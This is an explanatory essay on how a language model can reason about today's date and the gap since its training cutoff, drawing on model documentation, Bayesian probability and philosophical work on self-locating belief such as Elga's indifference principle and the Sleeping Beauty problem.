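# How a language model should reason about today's date and about what it cannot know

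## Training cutoff, release date and present date

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a sequence. Nearly everything it can state about the world comes from its training text, which its developers stop collecting at a point called the training cutoff. People then use the model for months or years, while governments change, prices move and newer models appear. The training text includes none of these changes. The model often has no clock either, so it has to estimate today's date. When asked who runs a certain company, it has to judge whether the name it learned is still the right one. Philosophers study uncertainty about the time as a question of self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is, as distinct from what the world is like. Statisticians face a closely related problem when they estimate the present state of an economy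 or an epidemic from late reports.

### From training to retirement

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting a very large body of text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that for its model Claude Opus 5 this text came to more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from web crawls, licensed collections, physical texts and material generated by other models. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example responses, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of output that people or other models rate highly.

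Testing comes next, and it takes time because there are many tests to run. Anthropic (2026) tested a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, before its October 2026 release with 600 single requests about elections, half harmful and half legitimate, and with longer simulated conversations in which another model tried to persuade Claude to break the rules. After release, a model stays in service until its maker retires it, usually in favor of a successor.

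The weights stop changing when training ends, so the model starts from the same weights every time someone runs it. Its output depends on those weights, the input and a random draw among the likely next tokens. None of these contains a clock. If a user sends only the question "What is the date?" in July 2026 and again in July 2027, the model assigns the same probability to each answer both times. It may well favor some year because its training text is full of dates, but that preference is also fixed in the weights.

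### Five dates for one model

Claude Opus 5 is still in service, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, the company's specification page, supplies most of the dates that matter.

| Date | Meaning | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | The date after which the maker collected no more text for training | May 2026 |
| Reliable knowledge cutoff | The date up to which the maker considers the model's knowledge most extensive and reliable | May 2026 |
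| Effective cutoff | The date up to which the model shows real knowledge of a given subject | Varies by subject; only testing can find it |
| Release date | The day the maker opened the model to customers | July 24, 2026 |
| Date of a call | The day someone runs the model | For customers, any day from release to retirement, which will not come before July 24, 2027 |

The lag is the time between the training cutoff and the present call. For a call to Opus 5 in early December 2026, the lag is six or seven months, depending on when in May the cutoff fell.

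For Opus 5 the training cutoff and the reliable knowledge cutoff coincide, but for some other models they differ. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* lists training data up to July 2025 but reliable knowledge only up to February 2025. Such a gap is unsurprising because people keep writing about a month long after it ends, so a collection that stops in July holds relatively little about June. Even the reliable date is an average over subjects. According to Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, knowledge tends to be solid on well-covered topics and thin on "anything rare, recent, or niche". A model might know about a national election up to its last week but about a minor software library only up to the previous year, so the effective cutoff has to be measured for each subject.

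Published cutoffs are also less exact than they look. Opus 5's page gives May 2026 for its training data, yet the training-content summary reports that Anthropic acquired some of the data as late as July 2026, the month of release. The table's definition, taken strictly, would then put the training cutoff in July. The late data may be mostly material such as prompts and ratings for post-training, which contain little news, but this is a guess. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025, while the company's Transparency Hub gives May 2025. Presumably August is the training cutoff and May the reliable one. But the Hub also reports that the public web data used to train the model runs to May, so the two accounts are not fully consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a single "knowledge cutoff" of April 30, 2026, and the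 phrase alone does not establish which kind of date that is.

A model's release date is not enough to determine its training cutoff. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a cutoff of June 2026 for each of its first four models, although the company had released them at different times that autumn.

### How a date reaches a model

A model's weights don't track time, so the model can get the current date only from its input. A date given there is called a stated date. It usually appears in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's first message. In October 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* described the prompt in Claude's website and phone apps as supplying the current date at the start of every conversation. By late November, its introduction no longer mentioned the date and used the company's current products as its example of up-to-date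 information. If someone returns to a conversation after a week, the stated date may be a week old unless the software has updated it.

Updates to those prompts do not apply to the application programming interface (API), which developers use to build a model into their own products. There the developer writes the system prompt or leaves it out. According to the documentation for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with models of the user's choice, the model does not receive the date or time automatically. Whoever sets up the program has to write a placeholder such as CURRENT_DATE into the prompt, and the software replaces it with the real value before sending the request. Some of the placeholders work only for chats in a browser. In an automated request, the software does not fill in the time zone placeholder, so the model receives the placeholder's name instead of a time zone. An earlier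 version of the documentation described the date as included by default, so even the people running the software could easily be mistaken about whether their model receives it.

A model can also get the date from a tool, which is a function that the surrounding software runs at the model's request. Open WebUI offers one that returns the current time. The model outputs a request in a set format, the software runs the function and adds the result to the input, and the model continues from there. This works only if something in the conversation prompts the model to make the request. Web search results show that the present is no earlier than the publication date of the newest article, but not how much later it is. Users also often reveal the date, either by stating it or by mentioning a recent event.

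OpenAI takes a different approach with some of its models, apparently supplying the date itself. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) reports sending GPT-5 only the words "current date" through the API and getting back the correct date, August 15, 2025. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so OpenAI was evidently inserting text that his prompt did not replace. In its guide to a later model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to leave the date out of their prompts because the model already has it.

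This helps unless a developer wants the model to use a different date. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a post on the company's forum, describes a test of a scheduling agent that had to stay fixed at one moment. The developer told several models to behave as though it were February 6, 2026. GPT-5.2 gave that date, but GPT-5 mini gave February 12, the date OpenAI had added, and reported high confidence. A model's input can contain two conflicting dates, one date, or, in many API calls, no date.

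### An example model and two questions

Suppose a company trains a model on text up to January 2026 and releases it in July 2026. A developer then calls it through an API, with no stated date, clock tool or search, and asks what the date is. If the model answers "January 2026" because its knowledge stops there, it will be wrong for every customer, since none could have called it before July. This example is invented, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists similar dates, with a cutoff of January 2026 and a release on June 9.

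The example model has to work out both what the date is and which facts it cannot have learned. If the developer adds that it is March 2027, the model can calculate that about fourteen months of events are missing from its training, but it still doesn't know what happened in those months. The capital of France is almost certainly the same, the latest version of a popular programming library has almost certainly changed, and for the head of a particular company the model has to weigh how often such posts change hands.

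A model may also receive a fact from after its cutoff without being told today's date. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. Opus 5's training data stops too early to cover this, so Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt of November 9, describes these events and adds that the model knows of them "only from this notice". From the notice alone, a model could infer that the present is July 1, 2026 or later, but not how much later. The prompt also warns that there may have been further developments since.

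A more modest way to help a model is to tell it where its knowledge ends. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a forum thread about a much older model, GPT-4o mini, someone writing for OpenAI confirmed that the company was adding a sentence with the knowledge cutoff to the system prompt. The poster explained that without this sentence, the model could not identify the limit of its knowledge and made more mistakes about the past year.

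### Credence and Bayes' rule

A model that cannot look up the date can still hold some dates to be likelier than others, and probability theory is the standard way to make that precise. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The credence someone has before a piece of evidence comes in is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence on the supposition that a given hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

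P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where the bar means "given". The bottom term, P(E), is the overall probability of the evidence, counting the cases where H is true and the cases where it is false.

A shop clerk receives parcels of glassware. She knows from past deliveries that 10 percent of parcels contain something broken. When she shakes them, 60 percent of the parcels with breakage rattle, and so do 5 percent of the intact ones because they are loosely packed. She shakes a new parcel and it rattles. How confident should she be that something inside is broken?

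Out of 1,000 parcels, 100 contain something broken, and 60 of those rattle. The other 900 are intact, and 45 of those rattle. Something is broken in 60 of the 105 rattling parcels, so her credence should rise from 10 percent to 60/105, or about 57 percent. Conditionalization means replacing the old credence with the old credence conditional on what one has learned, as she does here.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before she shakes the parcel, the odds of breakage are 1 to 9. A rattle is 12 times as likely from a broken parcel as from an intact one (60 percent versus 5 percent), so the odds become 12 to 9, which is again 57 percent. If she has several clues, she can multiply by the ratio for each one, as long as the clues are independent of each other given whether the glass is broken.

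If the parcel does not rattle, that is also evidence. It is then one of 895 quiet parcels, 40 of which have breakage, so her credence that something is broken falls from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent.

The rule cannot supply the prior. If the shop had used a more careful carrier, with breakage in only 1 percent of parcels, the same rattle would have left the clerk with about an 11 percent probability of breakage. She gets her prior by counting past deliveries, but the example model has no such count because its weights keep no record of its earlier calls and each call starts afresh.

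## Belief about what time it is now

The shop clerk can settle her question by opening the parcel, but the example model's question about the date is harder to settle. Suppose, impossibly, that the model had learned in training a complete and accurate history of the world up to 2030, with a date for every event, including its own release in July 2026 and its eventual retirement. If a user sent it only the words "What is the date?", it still could not answer, because the history does not show which events have already happened.

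### Knowing when things happen

In *Thank Goodness That's Over* (1959), the logician Arthur Prior argued against the philosopher N. L. Wilson, who hoped to replace tensed sentences such as "the leaf was green" with tenseless ones that carry a date. Prior's counterexample is the remark in his title. Someone who says it on leaving the dentist's is glad that the appointment is over, and no date conveys that by itself. She had known the date for weeks without feeling relieved. Nor is she glad that the end of the appointment coincides with her remark, since, as Prior asks, "Why should anyone thank goodness for that?"

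Prior also noticed that people can know what is over without knowing the date. Half the time he had forgotten the date and had to ask someone when he wrote a check, yet in this "perpetual dateless haze" he could still make himself understood about what was over and what was not. A language model is in nearly the opposite position, since it can give dates for thousands of events but may be wrong about which of them are over. For example, the example model's training text describes the June 2026 soccer World Cup as a future event, but the tournament has at least begun by the time anyone can use the model.

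In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry shows how a belief about what time it is now can lead to action. A professor wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, then suddenly gets up and goes. He believed all along that the meeting begins at noon, but he gets up only when he comes to believe that it begins now.

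One suggestion for replacing "now" is that the sentence "My meeting starts now" is true at some times and false at others, and the professor believes that it is true at noon. Perry therefore has him write the sentence on the board hours ahead, believing that it will be true for him at noon. When noon comes, the sentence is true and he believes that it is true at noon, but he may still be sitting there.

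### Centered worlds

David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes an extreme case of this kind of ignorance. Two gods know every fact about their world. They know that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. If one found out, he would know more than before, even though he already knew every fact about the world. Ball, in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, remarks that the case is easy to duplicate. A version about time needs only one god, who knows the whole of history but not which moment is present.

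Lewis concludes that some beliefs concern the believer's position in the world, and not only which possible world is the actual one, where a possible world is a complete way for things to be. A centered world is a possible world together with a person and a time in that world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), Andy Egan and Michael Titelbaum write it as a triple (w, t, i), for world, time and individual. The idea goes back to W. V. Quine, who considered a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. The same world might contain a cat on a roof and a very similar cat in a dog's jaws, so whether the cat has what it wants depends on which cat it is as well as on the world.

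Whether the World Cup takes place in 2026 depends only on w, but whether it is over also depends on t. Someone can therefore be certain of w and still have to divide their credence among several values of t.

Suppose the example model considers two histories. In history A, its maker retires it after one year of service, at the end of June 2027. In history B, it stays in service for two years. Invented credences show how the two kinds of uncertainty combine.

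| | The present is in the first year | The present is in the second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| History B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |

If the model then learns for certain that history B is the true one, the first row drops out, and its credence that the present is in the second year rises from 20 percent to 0.20/0.50, or 40 percent. The model now knows the whole timeline but is less sure of the date, because it has ruled out history A, in which the present could only be in the first year. Its remaining uncertainty is only about which time in history B is the present. How to divide credence between those times is a separate question. One answer is Adam Elga's principle of equal credence for indistinguishable positions.

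Lewis thought that probability theory could accommodate all this by replacing worlds with centered worlds and leaving everything else the same. As the table suggests, that is right for credences at a single moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later conceded that there was more work to do. Problems arise when credences have to change as time passes.

### The case against a special "now"

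Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that indexicals matter less than Perry and Lewis thought. They treat the famous cases as examples of a familiar problem, Frege's puzzle, in which a person believes something about an object under one name but not under another. In Perry's best-known story, he follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realizes that he is that shopper. In Cappelen and Dever's version, the shopper is looking for Clark Kent, who is making a mess, and keeps walking past Superman. When he realizes that they are the same man, he stops searching and tells Superman to clean up. His behavior changes much as Perry's did, and we can explain the change without a special kind of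 belief. On this account, the professor has merely failed to realize that "noon" and "now" pick out the same moment.

Cappelen and Dever also offer explanations of action that do without indexicals. François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, believes that ducking under the table will save François, and ducks. A friend could have all the same beliefs and wishes without ducking. They suggest that this is because only François can directly make François duck. On their account, an intention produces an action when it matches something the agent can do, and otherwise produces none. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, stress that this is only one way action could work. One possible case is enough for their argument because their opponents hold that action without first-person belief is impossible.

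The appeal to ability works much less well for time. The professor can walk down the hall at eleven as well as at noon, and his beliefs about the timetable are the same at both hours, so neither his ability nor those beliefs explain why he goes at noon. In *Temporal indexicals are essential*, Daniel Morgan bases a reply on this difference between persons and times. He grants that "I" may be dispensable, because each person may have, as Ruth Millikan proposed, a private mental name for herself with a fixed connection to her own movements. Such a name always refers to the same person, so it is not an indexical. No such name could replace "now". A single name for the present would have to refer to 3 p.m. at 3 p.m. and to 8 p.m. at 8 p.m., which would make it an indexical. If each moment had its own name, each name would come up only once, so it could not have a stable connection to action.

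A second reply, from Torre and Weber in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, is that objective information can resolve a Frege puzzle but not a self-locating one. A newspaper report that Clark Kent is Superman would end the shopper's confusion, but the professor can't learn what day it is from a newspaper unless he already knows that it is today's. Tomis Kapitan, reviewing *The Inessential Indexical* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds the case of someone with a failing short-term memory who floats in a dark, weightless chamber and thinks "It is quiet here now". This person may have no other way to identify the place or the time, so it is hard to see which two names he has failed to connect.

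Morgan's argument seems right about anything that has to choose when to act, but a language model may not have to make that choice. Cappelen and Dever imagine a chief executive so distracted that when he wants a beer, his assistants do everything needed for him to have one. Similarly, a developer can use ordinary software to run a model every day at noon and have it write a reminder. The reminder goes out on time without the model estimating the time, though the system as a whole still needs a clock. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right throughout, the user's question remains, restated as how confident the model should be that "now" and "March 2027" refer to the same month.

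### A person who has lost track of time

The closest human case in this literature is Lewis's insomniac, who lies awake through the night of February 13–14, 1978, wondering what time it is. He knows which night it is, where he is and that he will be awake for hours, but his thoughts at 3:49 are much the same as they were at two. Lewis says that the ignorance belongs to the man's momentary stage at 3:49, because the man as a whole knows which stretch of time he occupies. Calls to a model are like these stages. The example model might know that its service runs from July 2026 to some later year without knowing where in that period the present call falls.

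However, the insomniac has much more evidence about the time than a model does. He gets hungry, and the window gets lighter. Even without a window, people have some sense of how long they have been waiting, as does the prisoner without a clock in Frank Arntzenius's example. A model's weights and input are the same however long it has been since the previous call. Within one conversation, the model can see the order of the messages, but a reply after ten seconds looks the same as one after ten days unless the software adds timestamps.

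The insomniac also remembers going to bed. Perry mentions a man whose memory misleads him, Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years with the beliefs he fell asleep with, including that he is a young man. Most of those beliefs became false while he slept. But he can learn what year it is and remember it the next day. If a user corrects the example model on Monday, the call on Tuesday still starts from the same weights. Some products save notes from earlier conversations and add them to later inputs. Without something similar, the model starts every new conversation with the same outdated beliefs, as Rip Van Winkle did when he woke.

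A person has only one position at a time, so a name and a time identify it. But thousands of calls to one model can run in the same second, some with a stated date and some without, so the individual in the model's centered worlds has to be the call rather than the model. Some description usually fits only one lost amnesiac, who could use it to work out where he is from a sufficiently detailed book. To rule this out, philosophers use examples with mirror-image universes or pairs of amnesiacs with identical experiences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A popular model receives identical calls every day. Someone with a complete log of its calls could look up the date of a long, unusual conversation, but the question "What is the date?" on its own would probably match thousands of entries on hundreds of dates.

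People learn the word "now" mainly in conversation, where speaker and listener share the moment it refers to, but a language model learns it from text. The writers of that text used "now", "currently" and "this year" for thousands of different dates, often without giving the date. Pretraining even rewards adopting the writer's present, because treating 2019 as the current year helps the model predict the next words of a 2019 newspaper article. When a customer asks the model a question, however, "now" means the date of the question, and the training text contains nothing from that date.

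### Beliefs or accurate answers

Lewis counts as a belief any state that plays the causal role that common-sense psychology assigns to beliefs, so he would have to look at how a model works to decide whether it has them. Perry describes a test that lets us postpone that question. He imagines giving lost hikers a true-false exam. A hiker will mark "Mt. Tallac is higher than either of the Maggie Peaks" the same way before and after he works out where he is, but his answer to "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me" will change. The second kind of answer helps to predict which path he will take. Researchers can sort a model's outputs in the same way, for example by the year that its verb tenses imply, without deciding what produces them.

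The question then becomes which outputs are accurate. Take all the calls in which the example model receives one particular input, with no other clue to the date. Let f_k be the fraction of those calls that happen in period k, and let q_k be the probability that the model's answer gives to that period. Because the weights and the input are the same every time, treat the q_k as the same in every call. A common measure of error is the Brier score. For each period, take the difference between q_k and the truth (1 if the call happened in that period, 0 if not), square it, and add up the squares. A perfect answer scores 0 and the worst possible answer scores 2. The average score over all the calls works out as

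Σ (q_k − f_k)² + Σ f_k (1 − f_k)

where each sum runs over the periods. The model's answer has no effect on the second sum. The first is smallest, at zero, when every q_k equals f_k, so the most accurate probabilities are the fractions themselves.

Suppose 50 percent of the calls to a model happen in the second half of 2026, 35 percent in the first half of 2027 and 15 percent in the second half of 2027. If the model answers with exactly those probabilities, its average error is 0.605. If it is always certain that the date is in the second half of 2026, its average error is 1. If it is always certain that the date is in January 2026, when its training text ends, its error is 2 in every call.

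If the user wants a single date, a model does best by always naming the most likely period, which is right in 50 percent of the calls. A model that picks a period at random with these same probabilities is right in only 39.5 percent (0.50² + 0.35² + 0.15²). Since software usually draws a model's words at random from its probabilities, even a model with ideal probabilities could be right less often than if it always named the most likely period.

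The example model's credence can thus mean the probabilities that its answers express, whether or not it believes anything. Averaging the error over calls is straightforward if there is only one timeline. If possible timelines contain different numbers of calls, the answer with the lowest average error can differ from the one with the lowest total error, which is one way to arrive at the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. A practical obstacle is that the calls that determine these fractions all happen after the example model's training ends.

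## Giving equal credence to each possible present

Even without that obstacle, if the example model had a complete log of its calls, including future ones, it could not tell which of the matching entries was the present call. The Brier calculation favors giving each of them equal credence. A philosophical argument for the same rule uses a thought experiment about a villain on the moon.

### Elga's argument for indifference

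In *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), Adam Elga imagines Dr. Evil preparing to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from philosophers. They have built a replica of his battle station, where an exact duplicate of him is reading the same message. They will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the philosophers never send false messages. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, because he should be only 50 percent confident that he is the original.

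Another of Elga's cases is purely about time. O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car overnight and knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes, he should give each hour a credence of 1/2. Remembering no earlier awakening is no reason to favor 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Likewise, a language model has no memory of its previous calls, so the lack of such memories is no reason to think that the current call is the first.

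Elga argues for a general indifference principle, which says that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centers are in states that feel exactly the same. Without the restriction to one possible world, you would have to give as much credence to being a brain in a vat with your present experiences as to living your ordinary life, which Elga calls absurd.

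His argument for the rule is about a sleeper named Al. Researchers duplicate Al overnight, and in the morning neither he nor the duplicate can tell which one he is. Elga then adds a coin with a 10 percent chance of landing heads. The coin has no effect on the duplication, so it should not affect Al's confidence that he is Al. It does give him four possible positions, since he may be Al or the duplicate and the coin may have landed heads or tails. Elga makes three claims about the credences Al should have on waking:

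1. His credence in heads is 10 percent. He knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the toss.
2. On the supposition that he is Al, his credence in heads is still 10 percent, because the duplication happens either way.
3. On the supposition that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads is again 10 percent.

The second claim implies that "tails, and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". The third implies the same of "tails, and I am the duplicate". The two tails positions are therefore equally likely, and since tails has 90 percent in all, each gets 45 percent. "Heads, and I am Al" gets a ninth of that, or 5 percent, which leaves 5 percent for "heads, and I am the duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 45 plus 5, or 50 percent.

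To support the third claim, which is the controversial one, Elga changes the story so that only one of the two wakes up. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, the duplicate wakes if it lands tails, and the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes can work out that the supposition in the third claim is true. Al gave heads a 10 percent chance when he went to sleep, and Elga thinks waking gives him no new information about the toss, because someone was going to wake up in this state however the coin landed. If Al trusted his memories of being Al, he would have to be confident that the coin had landed heads. The duplicate would reason the same way after tails and be wrong, and the duplicate is the one who wakes nine times out of ten.

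Elga is uncomfortable that, on this view, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his station with hundreds of brains in his own mental state, each facing torture if it *did* surrender. The philosophers could have responded with thousands of brains of their own. Similarly, if someone used a script to send a language model "What is the date?" a million times on one Tuesday in 2027, that Tuesday would become the best guess for every call with that input. This is odd, but the guess would be right in most of those calls.

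### Weatherson's objections

Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, agrees that Al, waking in the coma case, has no reason to move his credence in heads up or down, but denies that this is a reason to keep it at exactly 10 percent. He relies on a distinction between risk and uncertainty associated with the economist Frank Knight. A spin of a roulette wheel is risky because we don't know the result but have good reason to assign it a particular probability. A war decades from now is uncertain because we have no such reason.

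New evidence can make a risky matter uncertain. In Weatherson's example, Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. Her credence that the die landed on 2 is 1/6 until she hears Mack celebrating. She then knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and she has no good reason to assign any particular probability to horse 2's having won. Al similarly learns on waking that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson would represent Al's state of mind by a set of probabilities, perhaps everything from 0.2 to 0.8, both for being Al and for being the duplicate. This treats the two possibilities alike without giving each a probability of 50 percent.

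Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) also object to the coma case. They argue that Elga's assertion about it is justifiable only if one already accepts the indifference principle, which would make his argument circular.

These objections make it doubtful that Elga has proved his rule, but the example model does not need the proof. If the history of its calls is known, the Brier calculation shows which fixed answer is most accurate, without relying on comas or duplicates. The calculation does assume that errors in all calls matter equally, which is a choice about what to measure. Weatherson's worry about false precision applies more strongly to the number of calls in each month, which is unknown and cannot be worked out by giving each call equal credence.

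Weatherson also raises a problem about the word "indistinguishable". In his example, a thousand duplicates of a student named Dakota sit in a ring of cells whose walls change gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green. Nobody can tell neighboring cells apart. If Dakota has to give equal credence to being in any two neighboring cells, she has to give equal credence to all thousand, although she can see that her own walls are green. Weatherson suggests that Elga could either deny that any two different colors are indistinguishable, or call two positions similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same positions. The problem hardly arises for a language model, because two inputs are either the same sequence of tokens or different ones.

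Another objection comes from philosophers such as Timothy Williamson, who hold that a person's evidence depends on what she knows. On this view, someone with hands may have evidence that a brain in a vat lacks, even if everything seems the same to both. This view may be right, but a model could not act on the difference in evidence, because it produces the same probabilities from identical inputs, even if the date they contain is true in only one case.

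The last difficulty is that Elga's rule compares only completely specific positions. In Weatherson's example, Leslie is locked in a trunk like O'Leary, but she also doesn't know the exact half-life of a new element. Because infinitely many values are possible, she gives each completely specific position zero credence. She therefore satisfies the rule even if she is certain, for no reason, that this is her second awakening. Weatherson instead applies the rule to broader descriptions, such as "the first awakening" and "the second awakening", provided that every world containing one also contains the other. A language model needs this broader rule because it is unsure of many things besides the date. But the condition fails when a later call may never happen, for example because the maker might retire the model first.

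### Counting calls and not days

When the history is known, Elga's rule gives equal credence to each call that has the same input, so a day with fifty such calls contains fifty possible presents. The invented log below covers only the example model's calls that consist of the question "What is the date?"

| Period | Matching calls | Credence if each call counts equally | Credence if each day counts equally |
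|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2026 (testing) | 200 | 10% | 14% |
| July–December 2026 | 1,000 | 50% | 29% |
| January–June 2027 | 600 | 30% | 28% |
| July–December 2027 | 200 | 10% | 29% |

Giving each day equal credence would put nearly three times too much credence on the model's last six months of use, when few people still use it, and too little on the busy months after release.

The log should include the test calls because the finished model has the same weights before and after release. Testers can call the example model in May 2026, although customers can't, so a model that gave May no credence would be wrong for those testers. How much credence the testing period deserves depends on the input. Customers probably ask for the date far more often than testers do, but for the exact wording of one of the 600 election requests that Anthropic used on Claude Haiku 5.5, most of the matching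 calls may have come before release. Conditionalization starts from these shares and adjusts them for evidence in the input that distinguishes one call from another.

### Why an even spread over the future fails

A model with no information about its retirement might try to give the same credence to every day after its training cutoff. Standard probability theory does not allow this if the days go on forever. If each day gets the same positive credence, however small, enough days will add up to more than 1. If each day gets zero, the total is 0, even though the present is certainly one of those days. Countable additivity rules out the zero assignment, because it requires the probability of an infinite list of exclusive alternatives to equal the sum of their separate probabilities.

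Weatherson raises the same difficulty against Elga. Dr. Evil has made infinitely many immortal duplicates of a woman named Morgan and written a serial number in invisible ink on each one's left leg. Every fifty years he wipes their memories and writes the number of wipes so far on the right leg. Morgan wonders whether her left number is at least as large as her right number. If her left number is 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible right numbers (0 to 57) are small enough, so the probability is 0, and the same holds for any other left number. But if her right number is 68, only 68 of the infinitely many possible left numbers (0 to 67) are too small, so the probability is 1, and the same holds for any other right number. Morgan seems able to reach either 0 or 1, depending on which leg she considers first.

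The statistician Bruno de Finetti accepted equal credence in each of infinitely many possibilities and gave up countable additivity. Weatherson would rather give up indifference. A language model can keep both principles because it will receive only finitely many calls. It should also assume some upper limit on the number of calls, because in another of Weatherson's cases the possibility of infinitely many duplicates causes a similar conflict even though it has probability zero.

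Spreading credence evenly up to some final date avoids the infinity, but the result depends almost entirely on the date chosen. An even spread over 100 years gives the first two years 2 percent and puts the average date 50 years away, while a spread over 10 years gives the first two years 20 percent. Neither spread accounts for the model's retirement, after which it receives no calls.

### Gott's argument from a known age

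The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last that also assumes the observer is at a random point in time. In *A grim reckoning* (1997), he recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. If his visit came at a random moment in the wall's existence, it had a 50 percent chance of falling in the middle half. At the start of that half, the wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. Gott therefore told a friend that the wall had a 50 percent chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

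Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, published a version with 95 percent confidence that leaves out the first and last fortieth of the total duration, so the future should last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, checked this against the 313 world leaders in power on the day the earlier paper appeared. The rule was right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one case still open.

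Gott would not use the rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. He also accepts that actual statistics can give better predictions. When the 1993 paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and the rule predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more. An estimate based on constitutional limits and the records of past presidents predicted between 226 and 2,796 more, and he served 2,795. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), Carlton Caves argues that the rule is partly right but lacks the universal predictive power Gott gives it.

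Gott knew the wall's age and estimated its total lifetime, whereas the example model has to estimate its own age, meaning how long it has been in service. Given a total service of 24 months with steady use, it could infer with 95 percent confidence that the present is between 0.6 and 23.4 months after release. If a user said it had been in service for 8 months, it could apply Gott's rule and expect between six days and 26 years more. With neither number, it can conclude only that it is probably not in the first or last fortieth of its service, which doesn't give a date.

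### When the length of service is unknown

Elga's rule divides credence among calls within one history. If the maker might retire the model early or late, the model also needs credences for histories with different numbers of calls. Assigning those credences is a larger version of the Sleeping Beauty problem.

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. They wake her on Monday, put her back to sleep with a drug that erases her memory of waking, and then toss a fair coin. They wake her again on Tuesday only if it lands tails. She knows the whole plan. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

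Elga argued in 2000 that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. Given tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely by indifference. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because nobody has tossed the coin yet, so "Monday and heads" and "Monday and tails" are also equally likely. All three positions are therefore equally likely, and only one of them has heads. David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2, because Beauty's credence was 1/2 on Sunday, she knew then that she would wake up, and in his view waking gives her no new evidence about the coin. His answer has the awkward result that if she learns it is Monday and conditionalizes, her credence in heads rises to 2/3 for a fair coin that is still to be tossed.

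The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines the general principles behind such answers in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). He starts with the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which says you should reason as if you were drawn at random from your reference class, the set of observers in the actual world you count yourself among. He ends by replacing observers with observer-moments, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. That suits a language model, because a call is more like a moment in a person's life than like a person. The rival self-indication assumption (SIA) increases your credence in a world in proportion to the number of observers in your position it contains. For Beauty, SSA keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 if the reference class includes only her own awakenings. SIA doubles the weight of the tails world because she wakes twice in it, which lowers the probability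 of heads to 1/3.

Now suppose the example model's maker retires it either 6 or 24 months after release, with equal probability. Release comes 6 months after the training cutoff, use is steady throughout, and test calls are few enough to ignore. If the model is retired after 6 months, the lag between cutoff and call runs from 6 to 12 months and averages 9. If it is retired after 24 months, the lag runs from 6 to 30 months and averages 18. Under SSA, the two histories remain equally likely, so the mean lag is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 18 = 13.5 months. Under SIA, the longer history gets four times the weight because it contains four times as many calls, so the mean lag is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 18 = 16.2 months.

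| | Credence in short history | Credence in long history | Mean lag | Chance that the call is in the first 6 months after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.5 months | 0.625 |
| SIA | 0.20 | 0.80 | 16.2 months | 0.40 |

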